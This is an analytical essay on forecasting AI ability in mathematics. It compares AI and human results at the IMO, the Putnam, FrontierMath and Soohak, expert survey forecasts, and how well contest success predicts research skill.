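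IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points, as Dawn (2025) reports. OpenAI stayed outside the official process and had three former medallists mark each proof independently, according to AFP (2025). A few weeks earlier, Joseph Myers had warned in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that a proper comparison with students needs the official marking schemes, which are not public. The schemes matter most for incomplete solutions, where they determine whether an idea earns one point or three, but OpenAI's 35 points came from five complete proofs, which anyone can read and check.

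Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two models then solved problem 3, which literally met that condition, but the problem was unusually easy for its position. Chen, one of its graders, solved it within about an hour, although he normally considers himself lucky to solve a third or sixth problem in four and a half hours. On his difficulty scale, problem 3 rates 25, problem 6 rates 50, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 rates 40. The systems that won gold in 2025 therefore had not solved anything as hard as AlphaProof did when it won silver.

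After the contest, Epoch AI read the proofs and found little sign of creativity. On problem 1, a person can see that removing a line from a triangular figure leaves a smaller figure of the same kind, but both models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion. On problem 3, they took the same direct approach as people. The improvement in reliability was clearer, since each model had only one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

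That gain may deserve more weight than Epoch AI gave it. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, gets the whole proof right 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Research proofs are often much longer, and a mathematician has to check them line by line if no computer can. A model that rarely makes errors could therefore be far more useful in research even if its ideas were no better.

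The medal depended on a close decision by the jury. Chen notes that 45 students tied on 35 points. Another 27 scored higher, so the jury could award 27 golds or 72, but no number in between. The usual proportions would have given about 52, and the jury awarded 72. If it had set the threshold one point higher, the same AI proofs would have earned silver, and the result would have been reported, and counted in forecasting questions, as another year without an AI gold.

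Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest problem of 2025 under Christiano's rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen. He had promised a smaller update in this case, and a forecaster who followed his reasoning should have ended somewhere between 25% and 40% for transformative AI by 2040.

### 2026: perfect scores

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Huawei announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 students matched. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote prohibited human intervention during the test and submitted the solutions of its model, dots-note-3.0, to the IMO's organisers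 for grading. The article includes Huawei's announcement of the score for its system, Celia, but does not describe the grading.

These results filled the gap that the 2025 paper had left. The median student scored nothing on problems 3 and 6, and even the winning Chinese team lost seven points on problem 3 and six on problem 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. A system that scored the full 42 points had solved both. But perfect scores bring the contest close to saturation, and they do not show how hard a problem either system could have solved.

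RedNote's result is also relevant to the open-source forecast. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family and that the company promised to release it. On 14 August, RedNote published a model named dots3-note Preview under an open licence (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). That was one day before the date Metaculus forecasters had estimated in 2025, but a month after the contest. The model would not have qualified under the Grand Challenge's original rule, which required publication before the first day of the contest.

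Other people privately tested models on the 2026 problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four and reported 42 points for each, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cline tested eight models and gave Kimi K3 only 35, with 4 points on problem 2 and 3 on problem 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in the same test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41.

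Cline used AI graders that were not told which model had written each proof, and a third AI system settled disagreements. It also ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, which can raise a total considerably. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of six problems would on average solve three in one attempt, but 5.25 if an evaluator kept the best of three independent attempts at each. Cline's method should therefore have favoured Kimi K3, yet it produced the lower score. Differences in the harness or the marking could explain the gap, and neither figure is as authoritative as a score from the IMO's graders.

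The cheapest gold-level score in Cline's test is especially sensitive to such choices. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an openly available model, scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. It earned 21 points for three complete solutions and 9 for partial progress on the other three problems. IMO graders award partial credit sparingly, so slightly stricter marking would have lowered the result to silver. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems completely, so its score depends much less on how partial credit is awarded.

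### Attempts, time and cost

Some mathematicians thought comparing AI models with students was unfair even when official graders marked the models' work. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) that models often generate several solutions and choose the best one. She compared this to letting several students work separately and then submit their strongest answer together. In 2025 OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once, at a cost the company did not disclose, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

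A time limit does little to correct for this. Students have four and a half hours, but a company can run a thousand copies of a model for that long and get 4,500 hours of work. The IMO said in 2025 that it could not validate how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google had also given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on IMO problems. Students study such material for years but cannot take it into the exam.

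How much these differences matter depends on what the forecaster wants to know. They make the result an unfair comparison between a student and a machine. But Epoch AI argued that AlphaProof's extra days were not very relevant to estimating when AI will be able to solve a kind of problem at all, because engineers can usually make a working method faster. Google's 2025 system supported that view by meeting the time limit one year after AlphaProof had needed three days, although the newer system used a different method.

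Costs soon fell too. In Cline's test, the best run of GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3.23 and the best run of DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 12 cents. These figures exclude the other attempts, but even several runs at such prices would cost little. OpenAI did not disclose its computing bill for the 2025 result, but within a year almost anyone could afford a gold-level attempt. A forecaster who discounted that result because it was expensive would have been more accurate about practical use for perhaps only a year.

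### From the medal to unsolved problems

In July 2025 mathematicians disagreed about what the gold medals implied for research. Junehyuk Jung, a professor at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, was the most optimistic. He suggested in Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) that AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians with unsolved problems, because he said models could now handle hard reasoning in natural language, which mathematicians use to work with one another.

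Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more cautious. In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, he pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought the need for long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data might all make such research difficult for AI. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

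OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, made it possible to put rough numbers on Litt's point. In it, Alexander Wei estimated that top human solvers need about 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 for an AIME problem and 100 for an IMO problem. Three months of full-time research is about 30,000 minutes, or 300 times as long as an IMO problem. In about three years, AI had gone from half marks on MATH to IMO gold, a hundredfold increase in the time humans need per problem. At that rate, it would reach three-month projects almost four years later, in 2029.

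Jung's forecast was closer. After the 2026 contest, Cline noted that models had already solved many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Litt still had good reasons to doubt the medal as evidence, because five contest proofs of easy to medium difficulty could not show whether a model could sustain months of research. But it would have been a mistake to treat weak evidence that research ability was near as evidence that it was far away. A forecaster who learned little from the medal should have kept a wide range of dates, including early ones, and looked for tests closer to research.

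## The Putnam competition and the surveys of AI researchers

Most of the IMO forecasts covered only the contest, not how much longer research would take. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her co-authors asked AI researchers both when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, and when it would prove publishable theorems. The time between the two dates is a rough measure of how much harder the respondents thought research was.

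### The contest and its human baseline

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, usually held on the first Saturday of December. Students work alone on six problems in the morning and six in the afternoon, with three hours for each session. Each problem is worth 10 points, so the maximum is 120. The graders expect full proofs and give little credit for partial ones.

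In many years the median Putnam score is 0, 1 or 2 points, although most entrants are keen students of mathematics. In 2024 nearly 4,000 students took part, the median was 2 and the best score was 90. A model that completely solved just one of the twelve problems would have scored 10 points, 8 above the median and 80 below the winner. Matching the median contestant is therefore a very different milestone from matching the winners.

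Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-like dataset summary*, gave the 2024 problems to six models from early 2025 and marked each proof out of 10. The weakest, DeepSeek's R1, averaged 1.1 points a problem, or about 13 in total, which was well above the median student's score. The strongest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 7.2, or about 86 in total, which was close to the winner's score. These totals are rough, because the markers did not have the official marking schemes and gave more mid-range marks than Putnam graders do.

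### AI results on the 2025 problems

By the end of 2025, several developers had reported scores in the winners' range. In November DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 problems, using a large amount of test-time compute. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data may have included them.

The contest of 6 December 2025 provided new problems. ByteDance reported that its system Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 within nine hours, while students had six hours. Like AlphaProof, Seed-Prover wrote its proofs in Lean. Numina-Lean-Agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, later proved all 12.

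The company Nous Research kept closer to the students' conditions. It gave its small open model, Nomos 1, two three-hour sessions and had a former high-ranking contestant mark the written proofs. Nomos 1 scored 87. A general model of similar size from Alibaba scored 24 in the same harness, so most of Nomos 1's score came from its extra training.

The Putnam's own graders did not award any of these scores, and an 87 on one year's problems is not equivalent to an 87 on another's. Seed-Prover also had three extra hours. December 2025 is still a reasonable date for when AI matched the best entrants. The 2026 contest was due on 5 December, so the 2025 results were the latest available on that day.

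### What the surveys asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 of about 4,271 people responded (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

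The contest milestone was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The research milestone was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and its full wording also required the AI to generate the theorems. Both milestones were worded the same in all three surveys.

Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible up to a year before anyone announces a result.

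The table gives the year in which the forecast chance of achieving each milestone reaches 50%. The "average curve" rows come from Grace and her co-authors, who fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The "median answer" rows come from *Through a Glass Darkly* by the writer Scott Alexander, who used the middle answer instead. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which lists the milestones expected to take more than ten years. The Putnam is not among them, so its date is 2033 or earlier.

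| Survey and method | Putnam | Publishable theorems | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, average curve | 2050 | 2059 | 9.6 years |
| 2016, median answer | 2051 | 2066 | 15 years |
| 2022, median answer | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 2023, average curve | 2033 or earlier | 2045 | 12 years or more |

The 2023 survey added the harder milestone of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The forecast was 27 years, or 2050, at least 17 years later than the forecast for the Putnam.

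These gaps are less reliable than the total numbers of respondents suggest, because each person answered questions about only a few randomly chosen milestones. In 2016, 45 people estimated a date for the Putnam and 31 for publishable theorems, so the gap of 9.6 years comes from comparing two small and largely different groups. In 2023 each milestone received about 250 estimates. The respondents were also experts in AI, and few would have known from experience how hard it is to publish in a top mathematics journal.

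### How wording and method changed the answers

The choice between an average curve and a median answer can move a date by years. Suppose three respondents give a milestone a 60%, 60% and 6% chance of being feasible within ten years. The median date is less than ten years away, because the middle respondent gives a 60% chance. But the average probability is 42%, so the average curve takes more than ten years to reach 50%. The difference between the 2022 and 2023 rows of the table therefore may not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about the Putnam.

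In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 2022 and 2023 like for like and found no clear change in either mathematics milestone. The estimated shift for publishable theorems was close to zero, with a margin of about seven years either way. The estimated shift for the Putnam was about three years earlier, but the uncertainty ranged from eleven years earlier to five years later.

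The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years in which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. People who answered in the second form consistently gave later dates, although someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both. In 2023 the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years in the first form and 34 in the second. If the mathematics milestones moved in the same proportion, a ten-year gap in the first form would be a twenty-year gap in the second.

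An even larger difference appeared when the surveyors asked about jobs instead of tasks. The 2023 forecast was 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for AI being able to take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and Grace and her co-authors could not explain the difference of about 70 years. Partly because the answers vary so much, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year. For full automation, it suggests a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

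Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought about these questions and gave a number of years that sounded about right for a hard problem. That number stays the same whenever someone asks, so the predicted date gets later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone in his comparison moved three years later. The two mathematics milestones moved earlier, and by more than any others. The median date moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam and 29 years earlier for publishable theorems.

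Either researchers had changed their minds about mathematics in particular, or the small groups who answered happened to differ. Google published Minerva's result on the MATH test while the 2022 survey was open, but the published medians combine answers from before and after it.

### What counts as a publishable theorem

To compare the expected gap with the real one, a forecaster needs a date for the research milestone, but the milestone's wording is vague. "Routinely" could mean once a month or on most attempts. It is unclear whether "autonomously" allows a mathematician to choose the field, discard nine weak results and submit the tenth. Editors of top journals also want theorems to be new and interesting, so a system could produce many correct theorems that none of them would publish. The word "today" fixes the standard at the date of the survey, but the surveyors did not say who would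 judge whether a theorem met it.

Summaries of the results loosen the milestone further. In the main text of their 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues leave out "routinely", "autonomously" and the requirement that the AI generate the theorems itself. Alexander's table refers to new theorems of similar difficulty to publishable ones, so the theorems no longer have to be publishable themselves.

If helping mathematicians find a new theorem counts as research, AI reached research before it reached the top of the Putnam. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes work in knot theory, published in 2021, that led to a new theorem. Mathematicians suspected that two kinds of quantity were related and trained a neural network to predict one from the other. They then checked which inputs most affected its predictions, used this to state a precise conjecture, and proved it themselves.

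FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, did more of the mathematical work. It used a language model to write and improve programs, some of which built larger cap sets (a kind of combinatorial object) than mathematicians had known. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved several other known results. But both systems need people to supply a formula that scores each attempt, and Ju and Dong note that neither develops the concepts or general theories that connect different areas of mathematics.

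The closest match to the harder milestone is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, so the proof may not meet the condition of no further human input. There is no agreed date for when AI will routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems, because the date depends on how often AI must succeed and how much people may help.

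### Were the researchers right about the order?

The surveys can be defended as wrong about the speed of progress but right about the order, though the correct order is weak evidence of foresight. The researchers expected the Putnam to come before a famous open problem, and it did, but someone guessing at random would put two milestones in the right order half the time. Even if a well-informed respondent was certain to get it right, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. The order was also easy to guess, since a system able to settle a famous open problem could probably solve problems written for undergraduates.

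The record on other milestones is worse. Alexander compared how soon the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve each milestone with which ones it had achieved by 2023, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it achieved any other milestone, but it had still not done so. AI had achieved only about ten of the 32 milestones by then, so the correlation might have changed later, but it gives no reason to trust the surveys' ordering in general.

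The defence also implies that all the forecast times, and so the gaps between them, should have shrunk by the same proportion. In October 2023 the respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years, and it did so after about 2.2 years, at least 22% of the forecast time. If they had been wrong only about speed, a long-standing open problem would have taken at least 22% of the forecast 27 years, or about six years, and been solved in 2029 or later. The Riemann hypothesis was solved after 3.1 years, little more than a tenth of the forecast time. Unless Alpöge's guidance disqualifies the proof, the researchers also overestimated how much harder research would be for AI than contests.

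The same calculation is more favorable to the 2016 survey. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 28% of the time those respondents expected. They expected publishable theorems to take 43.4 years, and 28% of that gives a date in 2028. If AI meets the full wording of the theorem milestone around then, the 2016 respondents will have been roughly right about the relative difficulty of the two tasks, even though their Putnam forecast was more than 20 years too late.

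The size of the gap matters most to forecasters who use a contest as a calibration point. A forecaster who added the gap from the 2023 survey to the date of the 2025 Putnam results would have expected AI to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis in 2042 or later, but AI did so less than a year after those results.

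## FrontierMath and Soohak: contestants and researchers on the same test

The surveys relied on AI researchers' guesses about how much harder research is than a contest. FrontierMath and Soohak, two large sets of new mathematics problems, allow a more direct comparison because former contestants and people with doctorates worked on some of the same problems as the models. On Soohak, the best human team was a group of undergraduates with olympiad experience, who outscored the team of researchers. But students who do well at the IMO also tend to publish more mathematics later, so a forecaster has to decide whether that link would hold for AI systems.

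### FrontierMath and its answer key

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, which keeps all but twelve of them private to limit contamination. The problems come in tiers of rising difficulty, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

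Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, so a computer can mark it. The model may use up to 1 million tokens to reason and run programs, and then submits a short program that outputs its answer. It earns one point if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. As on the MATH test, it does not have to prove its answer.

A model can therefore get credit for a problem without doing the work its author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. Searching the literature is a research skill, but this problem was meant to test reasoning.

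The answer key also had mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the test after correcting or removing 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. If the official answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

Those errors complicate earlier estimates of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the benchmark, even with repeated attempts. Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, without success. The estimate may be too low partly because of errors in the answer key, since a correct answer would be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

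### The human competition

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 to measure a human baseline. About forty people took part in eight teams of four or five. Some were undergraduates with very strong contest records, and others had or were pursuing a doctorate. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

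Seven of the problems were general and could be attempted by a strong undergraduate. The other sixteen came from Tier 3 and covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, fields Epoch AI had chosen to suit the experts attending. Each Tier 3 problem earned two points and each general problem earned one, with bonus points for solving problems in more than one field. The winning team received $1,000.

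The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and 19% on average. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five of the 23 problems (22%), each of which at least one team also solved. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 42%, so it does not show whether the model is better or worse than the average team.

The average understates what well-chosen experts could do, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI therefore also counted the problems that at least one team solved, about 35% of the total. That figure overstates human performance, because it gives people up to eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. Epoch AI thought the fair figure for these 23 problems was between 20% and 30%.

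Epoch AI made a further adjustment to estimate a baseline for the whole of FrontierMath, because Tier 3 supplied 70% of the competition's problems but only 40% of the full set at the time. It calculated the success rate in each tier, then weighted each rate by that tier's share of the full set.

| | On the 23 problems | Reweighted to the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 52% |
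| o4-mini | 22% | 37% |

The last row casts doubt on the method, as Epoch AI acknowledged. When o4-mini took the full test, it scored 19%, about half of the 37% that the reweighting implied. The competition's easier problems were probably easier than most problems in their tiers. If the reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the human baseline would be about 15% to 27%. Epoch AI still considered 30% to 50% the most informative range and expected AI to clearly exceed it by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 40.7%, which was still inside the range.

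People might also have done much better with more time. A team of five working for four and a half hours has 22.5 person-hours, or just under one hour per problem. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, while the model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Because the contest measured which problems people could solve quickly, it does not show how many they would have solved in a month.

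### Near-perfect scores on Tier 4

By September 2026 the human baseline was too low to be very useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. When GPT-5.4 came out earlier in 2026, all runs of all models combined had solved only 42% of the old Tier 4. The corrections to the answer key explain part of the rise but cannot explain most of it, because GPT-6 Astra also scored far above other recent models on the same corrected problems.

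The evidence suggests that contamination does not explain the high scores on FrontierMath, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and can see some of the problems. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic has no such access, and its model still solved almost nine problems in ten.

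High scores on Tier 4 also weaken an older objection. In early 2025 the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini had solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems, only slightly below its average across all tiers. The post suggested that about the same share of problems in every tier needed few ideas, and that the model was solving those. This was a good reason to discount a score of 28%, but it would be a good reason to discount a score of 97.6% only if nearly every Tier 4 problem needs few ideas.

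But the comparison with people has weakened as the scores have risen. The competition at MIT included no Tier 4 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's result has no measured human baseline. The problems span so many fields that probably no single mathematician could solve most of them. In that sense, the model is well beyond any one person, though mathematicians do not need such breadth for their work because they spend years in one area.

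### Soohak's five teams

Soohak has a larger human test with more clearly separated groups. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents several sets of problems that contributors wrote without AI assistance. The easier set, Soohak-Mini, has 702 problems, from high-school olympiad level to early graduate level. The Challenge set has 340 problems, mostly from graduate courses and the edges of current research, and contributors often spent a day or more writing a single problem. The Refusal set has 99 flawed problems with no well-defined answer, and a model earns credit only if it points out the flaw.

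For the human baseline, 25 people formed five teams of five. One team had computer science students with olympiad experience, three had mathematics students with different contest records, and one had researchers with doctorates in mathematics or computer science. Every team received the same 79 problems, 30 of them from the Challenge set, and had about four and a half hours. They could use the internet and mathematical software but no AI, and were graded only on their final answers.

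The five teams together solved 40 of the 79 problems, or 50.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 48, or 60.8%, with one attempt at each problem. It was the only model to beat the combined human score, although several models beat the best single team.

A team of mathematics students with olympiad experience, including one IMO silver medallist, attempted 38 problems and got 30 right. Its members divided the problems among themselves and checked one another's answers. A team with two IMO gold medallists came next, attempting 44 problems and getting 25 right. Its members worked in parallel and competed with one another. The researchers scored lower than both teams, despite knowing more mathematics.

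Son and colleagues attribute the researchers' result to a mismatch between the task and the way researchers work, rather than a lack of ability. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 79 problems, or about 17 minutes each, which favours people who are used to finding short solutions quickly. The problems also covered so many subjects that a researcher's deep knowledge of one could help with only a few problems. Even the students tended to avoid long problems with heavy notation, including some that were not especially hard, while the models put similar effort into every problem.

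The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Son and colleagues could have done so by giving the researchers a week, or only problems from their own fields. There was just one team of each kind, and conditions varied between sessions, so some of the differences may come from teamwork or motivation. Contest experience alone was not enough to do well, since the computer science students had nine IMO medals and honourable mentions between them but did worse than the mathematics students with contest records.

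Gemini 3 Pro outscored five people with doctorates, but so did some undergraduates. If the test ranks undergraduates above working researchers, whatever the exact reason, a forecaster cannot treat a model's rank on it as a measure of research skill.

### Contest scores and later careers

Among people, contest skill and research skill are related, although the Soohak result seems to imply that they have little to do with each other. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule matched the scores of about 4,700 students who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000 with their later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics.

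Each additional point at the IMO was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. A complete solution to a problem is worth seven points, so if those percentages compound, solving one more problem is associated with about 20% more publications and 36% more citations. The pattern is more striking because everyone in the data had already qualified for a national team, and correlations usually weaken when a study includes only the very best.

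Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. However, the Fields Medal only goes to people under 40, which favours those who started early. It is also so rare that almost no IMO gold medallists win one.

Students from rich countries may both score higher and have better chances of a research career, which could produce a correlation even if the contest measured nothing relevant. Agarwal and Gaule therefore compared contestants from the same country and year, and the correlation remained. They also compared students just above and just below the medal thresholds, who had nearly the same scores but different medals, and found no clear effect of the medal. The correlation therefore seems to reflect talent the students already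 had rather than the effect of winning a medal.

Contestants from low-income countries later produced about a third fewer publications than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores, and received fewer than half as many citations. Even among people, then, a contest score predicts research only in combination with the opportunities that follow.

### Why the link may be weaker for models

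A teenager has only a few years to practise for the IMO, and almost everyone who gets there has practised hard. The differences between contestants therefore depend largely on things that practice does not supply, some of which also help in research. An AI developer, however, can train a model on thousands of contest problems and have a computer check every answer. One developer may do much more of this than another, so a difference between two models' scores may mostly reflect how they were trained.

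A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a contest score is the sum of general ability and practice, research success is the sum of general ability and other skills, and these three components are independent. Let general ability and other skills each have a variance of 1, and let practice have a variance of *v*. The correlation between contest score and research success is then 1/√(2(1 + *v*)). It is 0.58 if students differ little in practice (*v* = 0.5) but only 0.24 if models differ much more (*v* = 8), even though general ability contributes as much to the score in both cases.

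Nomos 1 owed most of its Putnam score to extra training. A student who improved that much would almost certainly also have learned a lot of other mathematics, but a model might not have. Soohak's contributors noticed that when they changed the details of an old contest problem, strong models often solved the new version quickly. The models found problems that depended on ideas scattered across specialised papers much harder.

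Researchers also use abilities that contests don't need to test, because nearly everyone has them. A medallist who starts a doctorate can remember what failed last month, ask a colleague for help and get bored with a dull question. Agarwal and Gaule measured their correlation among people who share these abilities, so it cannot show what the same contest score means for an AI system that may lack some of them.

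Models with similar scores on Soohak's contest-style problems can have very different scores on its harder ones. The table gives average scores over three attempts for five of the eleven models Son and colleagues tested. All of them are older than GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Soohak-Mini | Challenge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% |
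| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.7% | 18.4% | 35.4% |
| GLM-5 | 63.1% | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.4% | 15.7% | 43.1% |

Grok 4.1 Fast scored within two points of the leaders on the easier set but 12 points below Gemini 3 Pro on Challenge. GLM-5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), had the lowest Challenge score in the table but was the best of all eleven models at spotting flawed problems. Son and colleagues conclude that open-weight models carry their skills over to unfamiliar mathematics less reliably. The comparison is unfair to two of those models, because a problem submitted through the main system entered the Challenge set only if GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and other large open models had failed to solve it. GLM-5 was not named in that filter, so its low score is better evidence for that conclusion.

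### Do all the scores rise together?

A strong reply to this argument is that the same models tend to do well on almost everything. If developers were mainly teaching models to pass particular tests, a model's high score on one test would not help much in predicting its score on another. The best evidence is Krakauer's finding that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in models' scores, which means that one number for each model's general ability would be enough to predict most of the differences between their scores. In the simple calculation above, it would mean that general ability varies much more than practice does.

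The Soohak scores partly support the reply. Across nine models, excluding the two open models that helped to select the Challenge problems, the correlation between Soohak-Mini and Challenge scores is about 0.8. A forecaster who knew only the contest-style scores could therefore have guessed the models' order on the harder set fairly well. But the correlation between Challenge and Refusal scores is only about 0.4, so models that were better at solving hard problems were not reliably better at noticing that a question makes no sense, an important part of research. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only nine models.

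Epoch AI has looked for the same kind of exception on a larger scale. It combines many benchmarks into a general capability index and has separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently scored higher in software, and lower in mathematics, than their general scores would suggest, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. GPT-6 Astra, which had set a record in mathematics, has the opposite profile. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports that it scored 170 in mathematics, and that it led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software by 164 to 167. These differences are only a few points, so they qualify the idea of a common factor but don't refute it.

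A more serious difficulty is that a common factor may come from comparing old models with new ones. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because older children have larger feet and know more words. Newer models are likewise trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which would raise scores on many unrelated skills at once. This matters less for forecasting, because if contest scores and research ability both improve with each generation, rising contest scores are still a useful sign that research ability is improving.

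The common factor also covers only the kinds of task included in the analysis. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are already specified and quick to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

Even with a perfect correlation, a forecaster could not tell from it how long the step from contests to research will take. If general ability fully determined a model's odds of solving a problem, every test would rank models in the same order. But a harder test would still require more ability, and nobody could work out how much more from the easier test alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 selected unsolved problems of Erdős's, with a budget of $300 per problem.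 GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved 3% of them.

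## First Proof and the open problems: from contests to research

FrontierMath and Soohak problems have answers that somebody already knows and a computer can check. First Proof, which eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, is closer to mathematicians' own work. It asks AI systems to write complete proofs for problems that mathematicians have solved in their research but not yet published. Public models solved two of the first ten problems in the organisers' preliminary tests, and in October one system solved nine of a new set of ten. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none of the new set, although one tester had credited Kimi K3 with a perfect score at the 2026 IMO.

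### How research differs from a contest

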